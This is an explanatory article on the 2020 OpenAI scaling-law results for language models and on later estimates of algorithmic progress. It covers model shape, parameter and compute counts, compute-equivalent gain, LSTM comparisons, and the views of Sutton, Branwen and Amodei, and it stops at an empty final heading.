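# Do Architecture Details Matter? The 2020 Language Model Scaling Results and Later Measurements of Algorithmic Progress

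## Loss, model size and compute: the terms of the comparison

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. How well it predicts depends on its size, the amount of text and computing power used to train it, and many choices about its design and training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI measured several of these influences separately in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They reported that performance depended strongly on size, data and computing power, and only weakly on the network's dimensions, such as its depth and width.

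The 2020 scaling results reported that changing a network's dimensions barely changes its loss, the usual measure of its prediction error, and many readers inferred that algorithms matter little. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a total reduction by a factor of many thousands. Whether the two findings conflict depends on what each group varied and what it counted.

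### Loss and its floor

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and the 2020 models had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Training adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The model is scored by its cross-entropy loss, which is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. Heintz (2026) shows in lecture slides for Linköping University that minimizing this loss on the training text is equivalent to maximizing the probability the model gives that text.

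Loss is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A model that gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats on that token, and the loss rises to 3.0 nats if the probability is one in twenty. A model that gave all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 10.8 nats. Some studies instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 3.0 nats is a perplexity of about 20.

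No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. After "she ordered a cup of", both "coffee" and "tea" are reasonable, and no amount of training can determine which one the writer chose. The loss that remains for this reason is called the irreducible loss. It varies with the dataset and should be the same for every model. Nobody can observe it directly, so researchers estimate it by fitting a curve to the losses of many models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) estimated 1.69 nats in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used 1.9 for a different collection of web text in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Kaplan and colleagues left the term out of their formulas. They noted that the entropy of language must be above zero, but saw no sign that their models were getting close to that limit. The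 irreducible loss affects how to interpret a percentage reduction in loss, because a model at 3.0 nats with an irreducible loss of 1.7 can improve by at most 1.3 nats.

### Transformers, LSTMs and the parameter count

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the transformer the standard architecture for large language models. It is a stack of layers with the same internal structure. Each token enters the stack as a list of numbers, whose length is the model's width. Each layer in turn adds its own numbers to those in the list, and the running total is called the residual stream.

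A transformer layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward block. Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes how relevant every earlier token in the context is and adds a mix of their contents, weighted by relevance. Several attention heads do this in parallel with different weights, so one head might link a verb to its subject while another tracks an open quotation mark. The feed-forward block then works on each token separately. It expands the token's list of numbers, usually to four times the width, applies a simple nonlinear function and shrinks the result back. A transformer's shape is its number of layers, width, number of heads and feed-forward width. Its aspect ratio is the width divided by the number of layers.

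The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is older than the transformer. It is a recurrent network, which processes text one token at a time and carries a state of fixed size from each token to the next. Course material from Aalto University dates the design to 1997 and describes its main component, a memory cell with three learned gates that control what the cell discards, takes in and passes on. Everything the network retains from earlier text has to fit in the state. The network can use a name from 500 tokens ago only if the state has preserved it through 500 updates, whereas attention in a transformer can directly access any token still in the context.

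The parameters of a network are the numbers that training adjusts, and for a transformer their count follows from the shape. In each layer, attention uses four matrices of size width × width, three to prepare the tokens for comparison and mixing and one to write the result back. The feed-forward block uses two matrices of size width × (4 × width). That makes 4 + 8 = 12 times the square of the width per layer, and for the whole model

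N ≈ 12 × layers × width²

N is the number of non-embedding parameters, which exclude the tables that encode vocabulary and position. A model with 48 layers of width 1,600 has an N of about 1.47 billion. A model with 12 layers of width 3,200 has the same N, though its aspect ratio (width divided by number of layers) is 267 instead of 33. The number of heads does not affect N, because the heads divide a fixed attention width among themselves. The 2020 team could therefore separate the effects of shape and size by changing the shape while holding N constant.

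Excluding the embedding tables matters most for small models. A model with two layers of width 128 has about 0.4 million non-embedding parameters. With the 2020 vocabulary and a context of 1,024 tokens, its embedding tables have 6.6 million, so a total that included them would depend mostly on vocabulary size.

### Training compute and power laws

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, costs about twice as much again. The total is six operations per parameter and token:

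C ≈ 6 × N × D

where D is the number of training tokens. One pass of the 1.47-billion-parameter model over the 22.9 billion tokens of the 2020 dataset comes to about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The formula ignores the cost of comparing tokens with one another in attention, which is small when the width is much greater than a twelfth of the context length (about 85 for the 2020 models). Shape enters it only through N. Two models of equal N and different shape thus cost about the same number of operations to train on the same text, although one may run faster than the other on real hardware.

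Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in parameters, data and compute, as long as the other two are not the bottleneck. For parameters the fit was

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N_c is a constant that depends on the vocabulary and has no deeper meaning. The power, 0.076, is the scaling exponent. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whether the doubling goes from one million to two million or from one billion to two billion. The exponent was 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute, so ten times the compute, spent in the best way, multiplied the loss by about 0.89. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes a power law is a straight line, and a larger exponent makes the line steeper.

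Hoffmann and colleagues used a formula with a floor:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited training data. A, B, α and β come from the fit. The straight line appears only after subtracting E from the loss, so exponents from fits with and without E are not interchangeable. The exponent of 0.050 from Kaplan and colleagues describes the whole loss, while the 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for a modern transformer describes only the part above 1.9 nats.

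### Compute-equivalent gain

Exponents describe how the loss changes with compute under one method. To compare two methods, researchers estimate how much compute the better one saves. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) called this the compute-equivalent gain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They introduced it for techniques that improve a model after its initial training, and later work applied it to training methods.

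To measure the gain from a new method, researchers train a model with it using compute C, then estimate C′, the compute the old method would need to match that model's performance. The gain is C′/C. If the new method reaches a loss of 3.0 nats with 10²⁰ FLOP and the old method needs 3 × 10²⁰, the gain is 3. Researchers have to divide each method's compute sensibly between parameters and data, or the gain will include savings from correcting waste in the old method. The measure counts only operations, so FlashAttention, which makes attention run faster on graphics chips without changing the number of operations, has a gain of 1 even where it makes training much cheaper.

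Gundlach and colleagues extended compute-equivalent gain from a single number to a function of compute. On a graph with compute on the horizontal axis and loss above the floor on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales, each method traces a falling straight line, with the better method's line to the left. The horizontal distance between the lines at a given loss represents the compute-equivalent gain, because equal distances on a logarithmic axis stand for equal ratios.

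If the lines are parallel, the distance between them is the same everywhere and the gain is scale-invariant. If the new method's line is steeper, the lines spread apart as compute grows and the gain is scale-dependent. The gain is proportional to C^(1 − a/b), where C is the old method's compute and a and b are the exponents of the old and new methods, so it is constant when a equals b.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates the contrast with one method that is worth 2× at both 10¹⁵ and 10²⁵ FLOP and another that goes from 2× to 1,000× over the same range. A modest difference in slope is enough to produce the second pattern, as these invented exponents show:

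| Compute of the old method | Gain, parallel lines (exponents 0.100 and 0.100) | Gain, diverging lines (exponents 0.073 and 0.100) |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP | 2× | 2× |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 2× | 45× |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2× | 1,000× |

An experimenter could not distinguish the two cases with a single measurement at 10¹⁵ FLOP, because finding the slopes requires measurements at several scales. A scale-dependent gain also has a definite size only at a stated compute or loss.

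Diverging lines also complicate estimates of progress over time. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which transformers are N times as efficient as LSTMs at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. An estimate of efficiency by year would show an extra tenfold improvement due to growth in compute alone, even if nobody had changed the transformer since 2018.

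### What "architecture" and "algorithm" can mean

Both words cover several things that researchers can change independently.

| Factor | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Depth, width, heads and feed-forward width at a given size | 48 layers of width 1,600, or 12 layers of width 3,200 |
| Architecture family | The kind of network | LSTM or transformer |
| Training recipe | Optimizer, normalization, position encoding, learning-rate schedule and similar choices | The Adam optimizer or plain stochastic gradient descent |
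| Compute split | The division of a fixed budget between parameters and training tokens | 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, or 70 billion and 1.4 trillion |
| Data quality | The text that the model learns from | Pages linked from Reddit, or a heavily filtered crawl of the web |

The 2020 finding about depth and width concerns a model's shape. In the same paper, Kaplan and colleagues also compared architecture families and found that LSTMs fell behind transformers on tokens late in the context. Using "architecture" to mean both shape and family therefore confuses the question of whether it matters.

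The compute split is the least obvious item on the list, because changing it alters neither the network's design nor the source of the text. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any extra compute to enlarge the model. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as many training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow in equal proportion, or about 3.2 times each. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had the same compute budget as the earlier Gopher but a quarter of its parameters and more than four times its training tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher across a large range of tasks. This work led to the textbook rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) restates; Gopher had about one. A better split lowers the compute needed to reach a given loss, so finding one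 counts as algorithmic progress.

Data quality is a separate matter, but many estimates of algorithmic progress include it. Ho and colleagues list better data among the improvements they have in mind, and their method could hardly exclude it, because they fit loss to parameters, tokens and calendar year, and the year trend absorbs any other improvement made over time. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* (2025), Beren Millidge objects that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for whatever remains after compute is accounted for. A newsletter from the research organization Epoch AI also calls the term "a bit of a misnomer" and prefers "software progress", which explicitly covers both algorithms and data.

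Other groups define "algorithm" more narrowly. Gundlach and colleagues use it for the architecture family, the training recipe and the compute split, and they trained all the models in their own experiments on the same dataset. Dwarkesh's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) reports an experiment that crossed training recipes from different years with datasets from different years to measure the contribution of each separately.

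## What the 2020 experiments varied and what they found

Kaplan and colleagues published their measurements on 23 January 2020. They trained many transformers, plus some LSTMs and recurrent transformers for comparison, and varied model size, dataset size, shape, context length and batch size. The transformers ranged from 768 non-embedding parameters (a single layer of width 8) to 1.5 billion. The finding about shape comes mainly from runs in which they held the number of non-embedding parameters, N, constant and changed one dimension at a time.

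### Data and training

The team trained every model on WebText2, a set of web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three karma, Reddit's score for posts. They took that score as a rough sign that people found the page interesting or useful. The dataset covered links up to October 2018 and contained 20.3 million documents, or 22.9 billion tokens, of which the team reserved 660 million for testing. Most of the reported losses are averages over a context of 1,024 tokens, so they combine predictions made with almost no preceding text and predictions made with a thousand tokens of it.

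A standard run lasted 250,000 steps. In each step, the model processed 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and the optimizer then updated the parameters once. A full run therefore covered 131 billion tokens, nearly six passes through the training text. By then most models were close to convergence, where further training hardly lowers the loss. The comparisons of shape therefore mostly measure the loss a model reaches after long training, and only indirectly how fast it gets there.

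The team trained most models with the Adam optimizer. Adam needed too much memory for models with more than a billion parameters, so the team trained those with Adafactor, which needs less.

### Changing the shape at a fixed size

The number of attention heads was the easiest dimension to change, because it does not affect the non-embedding parameter count, N. A model with 8 layers of width 512 has about 25 million such parameters whether it has 4 heads of width 128 or 16 heads of width 32. Kaplan and colleagues varied the number of heads at this size and plotted the loss against the width of each head.

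Feed-forward width is harder to isolate, because widening the feed-forward block adds parameters. The general formula for the count is

N ≈ 2 × width × layers × (2 × attention width + feed-forward width)

With the usual proportions, this reduces to 12 × layers × width². Doubling the feed-forward width relative to the model's width turns the 12 into 20, and the model must then be about 23% narrower to keep the same N. The team made this kind of adjustment at each point of the sweep, which it ran at 50 million parameters. Raising the feed-forward ratio therefore shifted parameters from attention to the feed-forward blocks, and lowering it did the reverse.

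Kaplan and colleagues changed the aspect ratio by adding layers and narrowing the model so that layers × width² stayed constant. At about 50 million parameters, a model could have 4 layers of width 1,024, 16 layers of width 512 or 64 layers of width 256, with aspect ratios of 256, 32 and 4. They found that varying the aspect ratio by a factor of 40 affected performance only slightly. At constant N, a model with an aspect ratio 40 times smaller has about 12 times as many layers and is 3.4 times narrower.

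Over a wide range of shapes, the loss varied by only a few percent. According to a note on the team's plot, 22% more compute compensates for a 1% increase in loss. The team also compared models much larger than those used in the sweeps of heads and feed-forward width. A model with 6 layers of width 4,288 reached a loss within 3% of one with 48 layers of width 1,600, the shape of the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The team also trained a 207-layer model of about the same size.

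| Layers | Width | Aspect ratio | Non-embedding parameters | Parameters in embedding tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4,288 | 715 | 1.32 billion | 220 million |
| 48 | 1,600 | 33 | 1.47 billion | 82 million |
| 207 | 768 | 3.7 | 1.47 billion | 39 million |

The 6-layer model is about 10% smaller than the 48-layer one, so it should do slightly worse whatever its shape. The team corrected for such size differences with its fitted curve for L(N), in which the constant N_c is 8.8 × 10¹³. The curve gives 2.326 nats at 1.32 billion parameters and 2.307 nats at 1.47 billion, a difference of 0.8% from size alone. Kaplan and colleagues do not specify whether their 3% is the difference before or after this correction. If it is the raw difference, shape explains at most about 2.2%.

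This comparison is also less reliable than the ones at smaller sizes. The largest models had not fully converged, and they may have overfitted slightly, learning peculiarities of the training text that do not carry over to new text. The team's rule of thumb implies that a model of 1.47 billion parameters needs about 30 billion tokens to keep overfitting negligible, but WebText2 had 22.9 billion.

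The flat curve does have a lowest point. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) put the optimal aspect ratio for language at about 100. The 48-layer and 6-layer models have ratios of 33 and 715, on either side of that optimum, so comparing them may understate how far the worse one falls short of the best shape. In a recent test at a similar size, *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) found that a 36-layer model consistently beat a 9-layer model with the same 1.01 billion parameters.

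The 2020 team tested whether depth matters more for text unlike the training data. They compared models of different depths, each with about 1.5 billion parameters, on Wikipedia, two collections of books and the Common Crawl web crawl. Depth had no visible effect on how well the models generalized, and their loss on these texts followed their loss on WebText2, the training dataset. The one oddity was a 12-layer model that overfitted one of the book collections, which the team found surprising and had not seen in other experiments.

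Kaplan and colleagues offered a conjecture about why depth mattered so little, but the 2020 experiments did not test it. Other researchers had suggested that very deep image-recognition networks behave like ensembles, or many shallower networks whose outputs add up. If deep transformers worked the same way, splitting a given number of parameters into more or fewer layers would make little difference.

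### Leaving out the embedding tables

The weak effect of depth appears only when the parameter count N excludes the embedding tables. When Kaplan and colleagues plotted loss against all parameters, performance seemed to depend strongly on the number of layers as well as on size. When they excluded the embeddings, models of different depths converged on a single line.

The embedding tables have one row for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary and one for each of the 1,024 positions in the context, and every row is as long as the model is wide. Their size therefore depends on the model's width, not its depth. At a given N, a shallower model has to be wider, so its tables are larger.

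A model with 2 layers of width 512 and one with 8 layers of width 256 both have 6.3 million non-embedding parameters. The embedding tables add 26.3 million to the 2-layer model and 13.1 million to the 8-layer model, for totals of 32.5 and 19.4 million. If the two reach about the same loss, a graph against total parameters makes the shallow model appear to need two-thirds more parameters. The extra parameters are nearly all vocabulary entries, which seem to contribute little. Kaplan and colleagues took the cleaner trend against non-embedding parameters as a sign that the embedding matrix could be smaller without hurting performance.

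The excluded vocabulary table also takes part in the computation. To assign a probability to every possible next token, a model compares its final list of numbers with all 50,257 vocabulary rows, which takes about 2 × width × 50,257 operations per token. For the 8-layer model in the example, that is 26 million operations, twice the 13 million that its layers need. For the 2-layer model, it is 51 million. The team's compute totals omit this step, so small models with the same N can differ considerably in how much computation they actually need. The discrepancy is smaller for larger models. In the billion-parameter comparison, this step adds about 5% to the computation of the 48-layer model and 16% to that of the 6-layer model.

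Even when embedding parameters were not counted, models with fewer than two layers or extreme ratios of depth to width deviated significantly from the common line. The graph of loss against compute has a visible lump where the models go from one layer to two, and the team left one-layer models out of its power-law fits. Levine, Wies and colleagues (2020), in *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention*, pointed out that in the same data, depth clearly helps up to 6 layers, and that the conclusion about depth is based on the networks with more than 6.

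### LSTMs and recurrent transformers

Kaplan and colleagues also compared the transformer with two other kinds of network. They trained LSTMs of one, two and four layers on the same dataset and with the same context length. At equal N, the transformers had a lower average loss, and their lead widened as the models grew.

The team then broke the loss down by position in the context. LSTMs predicted early tokens as well as transformers did, but their loss levelled off after fewer than 100 tokens, while the transformers' loss kept falling through the whole context. More than 90% of the positions in a 1,024-token context come after the hundredth, so the average loss depends mostly on positions where transformers predict better. With a 50-token context, the same networks might have looked almost equal. Kaplan and colleagues attributed the transformers' advantage to better use of long contexts.

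For a transformer of a given size, the loss fell roughly as a power law in the token's position in the context. Larger transformers reached a lower loss at the end of the context and also improved faster over the early tokens, which suggests that they need less text to recognize a pattern. During training, models learned short-range patterns before longer-range ones.

Context length in training mattered too. Even fairly small transformers trained on 8-token contexts could beat the largest models trained on 1,024-token contexts on the very first tokens. So although LSTMs and transformers with the same long context did about equally well on early tokens, this does not mean that either had reached the best possible loss there.

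"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" describes its LSTM comparison as brief. The comparison shows that architecture family affects the loss and that the effect is larger in bigger models. However, it plots loss against parameters and does not estimate a compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more compute an LSTM would need to match a given transformer.

The recurrent transformer, or Universal Transformer, applies the same weights several times in succession, whereas an ordinary transformer has separate weights in every layer. A network that applies its weights four times therefore performs about four times as many operations per parameter. Kaplan and colleagues found that recurrent transformers reached a slightly lower loss than standard ones with the same number of parameters, but a slightly higher loss than standard ones using the same number of operations.

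This matters for the claim that size determines performance. In a standard transformer, each parameter is used once per token, so N measures both how much the network can store and how much computation it does per token. Reusing weights separates the two, which the shape sweeps could not do because they included only standard transformers.

### Learning-rate schedules and random variation

The learning rate sets how far the optimizer moves the parameters at each step, and a schedule changes it during training. In the standard schedule, the rate rose steadily for the first 3,000 steps and then fell to zero along a cosine curve. To test how much the schedule mattered, the team trained a model of 3 million parameters with a range of alternatives, including linear decay and several faster and slower declines.

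The choice made little difference under certain conditions. The learning rates had to add up to a large enough total over the run, the schedule had to begin with a warm-up, and it had to end close to zero. Among schedules that met these conditions, the differences in loss looked like statistical noise. The finding is easy to overstate, because schedules that broke the conditions did do worse. The level of the learning rate also needed attention. Large models diverged at rates that small models tolerated, so for most runs the team set the rate by a formula:

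learning rate ≈ 0.003239 − 0.0001395 × ln N

The formula gives 0.0013 for a million parameters and 0.00035 for a billion. Kaplan and colleagues expected that others could improve on it and warned that it breaks down above 10 billion parameters. Its output reaches zero at about 12 billion.

From the schedule experiment, the team also estimated that the final loss varies randomly by about 0.05 nats between runs that ought to be equivalent, and they advised averaging several runs to confirm any smaller improvement. Elsewhere in the paper, they estimated the variation between random seeds, the starting numbers that determine a run's random choices, at about 0.02 nats. This variation seemed roughly the same for models of all sizes.

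Random variation of this size limits how small a difference between shapes the experiments could detect. The fitted curve gives a loss of about 3.0 nats at 50 million parameters, so 0.05 nats is 1.7% of the loss, and a 1% difference between two single runs could be chance. A 3% gap between the 6-layer and 48-layer models would be about 0.07 nats, only a little above the larger noise estimate. The data support the claim that no reasonable shape was drastically worse than another, but they are much weaker evidence that the remaining differences are zero. A single pair of runs could have missed a modest improvement to a transformer.

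### What the team did not vary

The team trained every model on WebText2 or a subset of it, the smallest containing 22 million tokens. The subsets varied only the quantity of text, and the team never compared WebText2 with a better- or worse-filtered collection of the same size. They used other collections, such as Wikipedia, only for testing. A change in data quality could have shifted the whole curve, but the experiments didn't measure how far.

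The sweeps changed the number of heads in a transformer layer and the width of its feed-forward block, but they did not test alternatives to the attention mechanism, the feed-forward nonlinearity, the normalization or the position encoding. The tokenizer also stayed the same. The largest models used Adafactor instead of Adam because memory was limited, so the switch was not a controlled comparison of optimizers.

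Kaplan and colleagues listed several caveats in an appendix. They did not experiment with regularization, the methods that discourage overfitting. They used one such method, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, at a constant rate of 10%. They also did not try data augmentation, which creates altered copies of training examples. They wrote that improvements in either could alter the results "quantitatively or qualitatively". They tuned learning rates but said they might have neglected another setting with an important effect on scaling, such as momentum or the scale of the initial parameters. Their fits were poor for the smallest datasets, and their compute formula becomes unreliable when the context is very long relative to the width.

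They also showed that their formulas could not all hold indefinitely. They advised spending most extra compute on larger models, so the amount of training text would grow slowly. Eventually, the compute formula would predict a lower loss than the data formula allows for that much text. They estimated that this would happen at around a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats, though these values could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. They expected their laws to break down at or before that point.

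"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also left open whether lower loss improves performance on useful tasks. It noted that smooth improvement in loss might hide abrupt changes in what models can do. The same caution applies to its findings on model shape, since two models with equal loss may not be equally good at every task.

### How the authors described the result

The paper states its conclusion more broadly in some places than in others. In the abstract, Kaplan and colleagues gave width and depth as examples of architectural details with "minimal effects within a wide range". In their summary of findings, they wrote that "within reasonable limits" performance depended "very weakly on other architectural hyperparameters such as depth vs. width". A hyperparameter is a setting that researchers choose before training, such as the number of layers. The term doesn't usually cover the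 choice of architecture family.

Later passages have fewer qualifications. The comparison with research on image models calls the precise architectural hyperparameters "unimportant compared to the overall scale of the language model", and the discussion reports "very weak dependence on many architectural and optimization hyperparameters". The experiments support these statements for the shape dimensions and the learning-rate schedules, within the ranges that the team tried. A reader who saw only the broader statements could easily suppose that the team had tested many designs of the transformer layer and found them interchangeable.

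In the discussion, Kaplan and colleagues also suggested that their formulas might be seen as analogous to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas to the number of molecules in it. They wrote that the gas law is independent of "most of the details" of a gas's microscopic constituents. The same equation works for helium and nitrogen, for example, although their molecules are very different. In the analogy, loss, model size and data correspond to the large-scale quantities, and the details of the network correspond to the molecules.

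The 2020 team had no theory from which to derive their scaling laws, and they cautioned that without one it was difficult to know when the laws could be trusted. They described their results as a thermodynamics that still needed a statistical mechanics, the theory that explains the behaviour of a gas through its molecules. Physicists can derive the gas law from the motion of molecules, so they know when to expect it to fail, for instance in a gas so dense that the molecules interact strongly. The team's own LSTM results show one limit of the analogy, since changing the kind of network while holding the data and context length constant gave a different curve.

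## Three readings of the result

A language model has been compared to a gas, whose behaviour does not depend on its molecules. Many readers concluded from this comparison that design details matter little in AI generally, and that computing power and data decide how good a model is. Others accept the same measurements but think that researchers steadily find better methods, which multiply what each unit of compute achieves. A third group credits a few large changes and better training data, and thinks that the many small changes to the transformer have added little.

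### Scale and data decide

The belief that scale matters most is older than the 2020 experiments. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the end, "by a large margin". The chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search, while most computer-chess researchers had tried to program human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods that used much more computation beat methods built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

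Sutton attributed the pattern to the falling cost of computing. A researcher with a fixed amount of compute can improve a system mainly by adding human knowledge to it. But far more compute becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, and the systems best able to use it then outperform the others. Built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, he wrote, but in the long run it "plateaus and even inhibits further progress".

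Sutton's argument concerns human knowledge about a subject, such as the structure of chess or the sounds of speech. It does not imply that all algorithms are equally good. Search and learning are algorithms, and Sutton praised them because they keep improving as compute grows. He also noted that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small filter across a whole image. A reader could accept his essay and still expect a better general-purpose architecture to make a large difference.

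Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling paper at OpenAI and now heads Anthropic, considers Sutton's lesson basically the same as a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017. He described that document, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", to Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). It covered robotics and game-playing systems as well as language. He claimed that "all the cleverness, all the techniques" matter little compared with about seven things. The first four are raw compute, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, and the length of training. The fifth is an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting text or reaching a goal. The last two concern normalization and conditioning, which keep the calculations in a large network numerically stable.

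Amodei told Patel that he still holds this hypothesis and has seen little evidence against it. He now sees the same pattern in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. Scores on mathematics contests and many other tasks rise with the logarithm of training time.

The list leaves more room for design than the slogan suggests, since it includes data quality and two parts of the training recipe. It fits the idea that a network must meet certain requirements before it can scale at all. Information and training signals have to pass through many layers without growing out of control or fading away. On this account, an architecture can fail badly if it doesn't meet these requirements, but those that do perform much alike because further refinement adds little.

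OpenAI put the shape result to practical use within months. GPT-3, announced in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as the largest GPT-2. Its architecture was nearly the same, except that some layers used a sparser form of attention. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues explained that they chose the exact dimensions of GPT-3 and seven smaller models to suit the hardware. They divided each model among graphics chips by depth and width, to limit data transfer and balance the load. They justified this by citing Kaplan and colleagues, who found that loss is "not strongly sensitive to these parameters within a reasonably broad range". Their decision required only that a convenient shape barely raise loss, but GPT-3 was over 100 times larger than any model in the shape sweeps.

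GPT-3 also became the best-known evidence for the scale view. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the independent writer Gwern Branwen called its architecture "magnificently obsolete" and its training method the dumbest possible. Yet GPT-3 could learn new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, which nobody had designed it to do. Branwen attributed this ability to scale, since little else had changed from GPT-2.

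Branwen's strong scaling hypothesis holds that "once we find a scalable architecture", researchers can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge. Branwen saw the transformer as only one such architecture and thought that recurrent networks such as LSTMs "probably would've worked" too, at greater expense, because the transformer's advantage seemed to be mostly efficiency. In a footnote, Branwen pointed to several papers that had found close relationships between transformers and older kinds of network, which suggested that transformers were easier to train on current hardware but had no fundamentally new ability.

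Branwen also collected cases in which design seemed to matter less as systems grew. Plain fully connected networks did surprisingly well on many tasks, and elaborate optimizers lost their lead over simple ones such as Adam at larger batch sizes. If this held generally, the compute-equivalent gain from a method would shrink with scale, and a gain measured in a small experiment could disappear in a large one.

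Other parts of the essay fit less well with the claim that algorithms hardly matter. In one footnote, Branwen points out that OpenAI had not optimized even basic settings such as widths, which could make quite a difference in image-recognition networks. Another footnote projects the cost of a model that predicts text as well as a person does, assuming that better hardware and algorithms together halve the cost every 16 months. Branwen's case for scale therefore did not depend on shape being unimportant or on algorithms no longer improving.

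### From the shape result to the pace of progress

None of these writers set out a complete argument from the 2020 measurements to the pace of AI progress. Readers who drew that conclusion needed something like the following steps:

1. At a given size, a transformer's shape barely affects its loss.
2. Other architecture families scale in the same way as transformers.
3. Therefore algorithmic details matter little.
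4. Therefore compute and data set the pace of progress.

Kaplan and colleagues measured the effect of shape within the ranges they tried. Their result supports the claim that details in general matter little only if shape is a fair sample of everything researchers can change. Shape may be a fair sample, because researchers thought depth important enough to name deep learning after it, and if even depth hardly matters at a given size, less prominent choices may matter less still. But changing the shape only rearranges the same operations. The shape sweeps did not test a different optimizer, which changes how the network learns, or a different attention mechanism, which changes which information reaches each token.

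AI safety writers debated the claim about other architecture families soon after GPT-3 appeared. One position was that people were paying too much attention to architecture, because almost any architecture improves with more data and capacity if researchers tune it. On this view, GPT-3 stood out because of its task. Predicting text is hard enough that solving it might require general intelligence, the data is plentiful, and companies can afford the cost of improvement. Recurrent networks would probably improve in the same way but perform worse in absolute terms.

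People who took this position conceded that architecture affects both the height of the scaling line (where performance starts) and its slope (how fast performance improves). The claim that other families "scale in the same way" is ambiguous. It could mean only that they improve with size, in which case an LSTM might still need a thousand times the compute of a transformer. Even if it means that the lines are parallel, the transformer's gain could be tenfold at every scale. The choice of family matters little only if the lines are both parallel and close together.

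By 2021, AI safety writers were arguing about the LSTM comparison. Some who expected AI to advance gradually did not consider the transformer a sudden breakthrough, because its measured advantage looked too small. Their critics replied that LSTMs with more than 100 million parameters hardly existed, because their performance had stopped improving much at that size. They argued that without the transformer, a company that spent millions of dollars on a recurrent GPT-3 would have been disappointed and stopped there. The gradualists answered that researchers had already been combining LSTMs with attention before 2017, so the field would have kept improving without the transformer.

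The final step, from single details to the pace of progress, has a separate weakness, because many changes that each matter little may together matter a lot. Moreover, a scaling law describes a fixed method and doesn't predict how soon a better one will replace it. The scaling hypothesis is the much bolder prediction that continuing along such curves will lead to general intelligence. Even experts conflate the two. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei called the idea his group had recognized in 2019 and 2020 "scaling laws, or the scaling hypothesis".

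### Better algorithms multiply compute

Amodei has also argued that algorithms keep improving. After the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the performance of American models at lower cost, he wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that the field constantly finds ways to make training more efficient. He called these ideas compute multipliers. With a multiplier of 2, a $5 million training run achieves the result of a $10 million one. He wrote that every frontier company regularly finds such multipliers, often small (about 1.2), sometimes medium (about 2), and occasionally very large (about 10).

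Small efficiency gains compound quickly if none reduces the benefit of the others. Four gains of 1.2x each combine to 2.1x, and ten combine to 6.2x. They also multiply the effect of extra compute, so a company that uses ten times the compute with a method ten times as efficient gets what the old method would have achieved with 100 times the compute. With the exponent of 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues measured, its loss falls by 21%, compared with 11% from the extra compute alone.

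This view can explain why progress looks like the result of scale. Amodei argued that companies spend everything they save through efficiency on training smarter models, because better models are so valuable. Budgets therefore keep rising while methods improve, and an observer who sees only the budgets may credit them with all the progress.

Amodei applied the same reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, the company's base model. He guessed that improvements shift the curve by a factor of about 4 a year, so a model as good as the American ones of the previous year should cost three to four times less to train. He judged DeepSeek-V3 to be worse than those models by a factor of about 2 on the scaling curve, so a training cost eight times lower would have been "on trend". He credited DeepSeek with impressive innovations, including further development of mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of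 the network for each token. But he saw the model as an expected part of a continuing fall in costs.

His illustration assumes that gains are scale-invariant, because the same multiplier halves the cost of both a $10 million run and a $100 million run. His multipliers also cover more than the compute-equivalent gain. He expressed them in dollars and included ways of running a model more efficiently on the same hardware, which may not reduce the number of operations.

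### Whether Amodei can hold both positions

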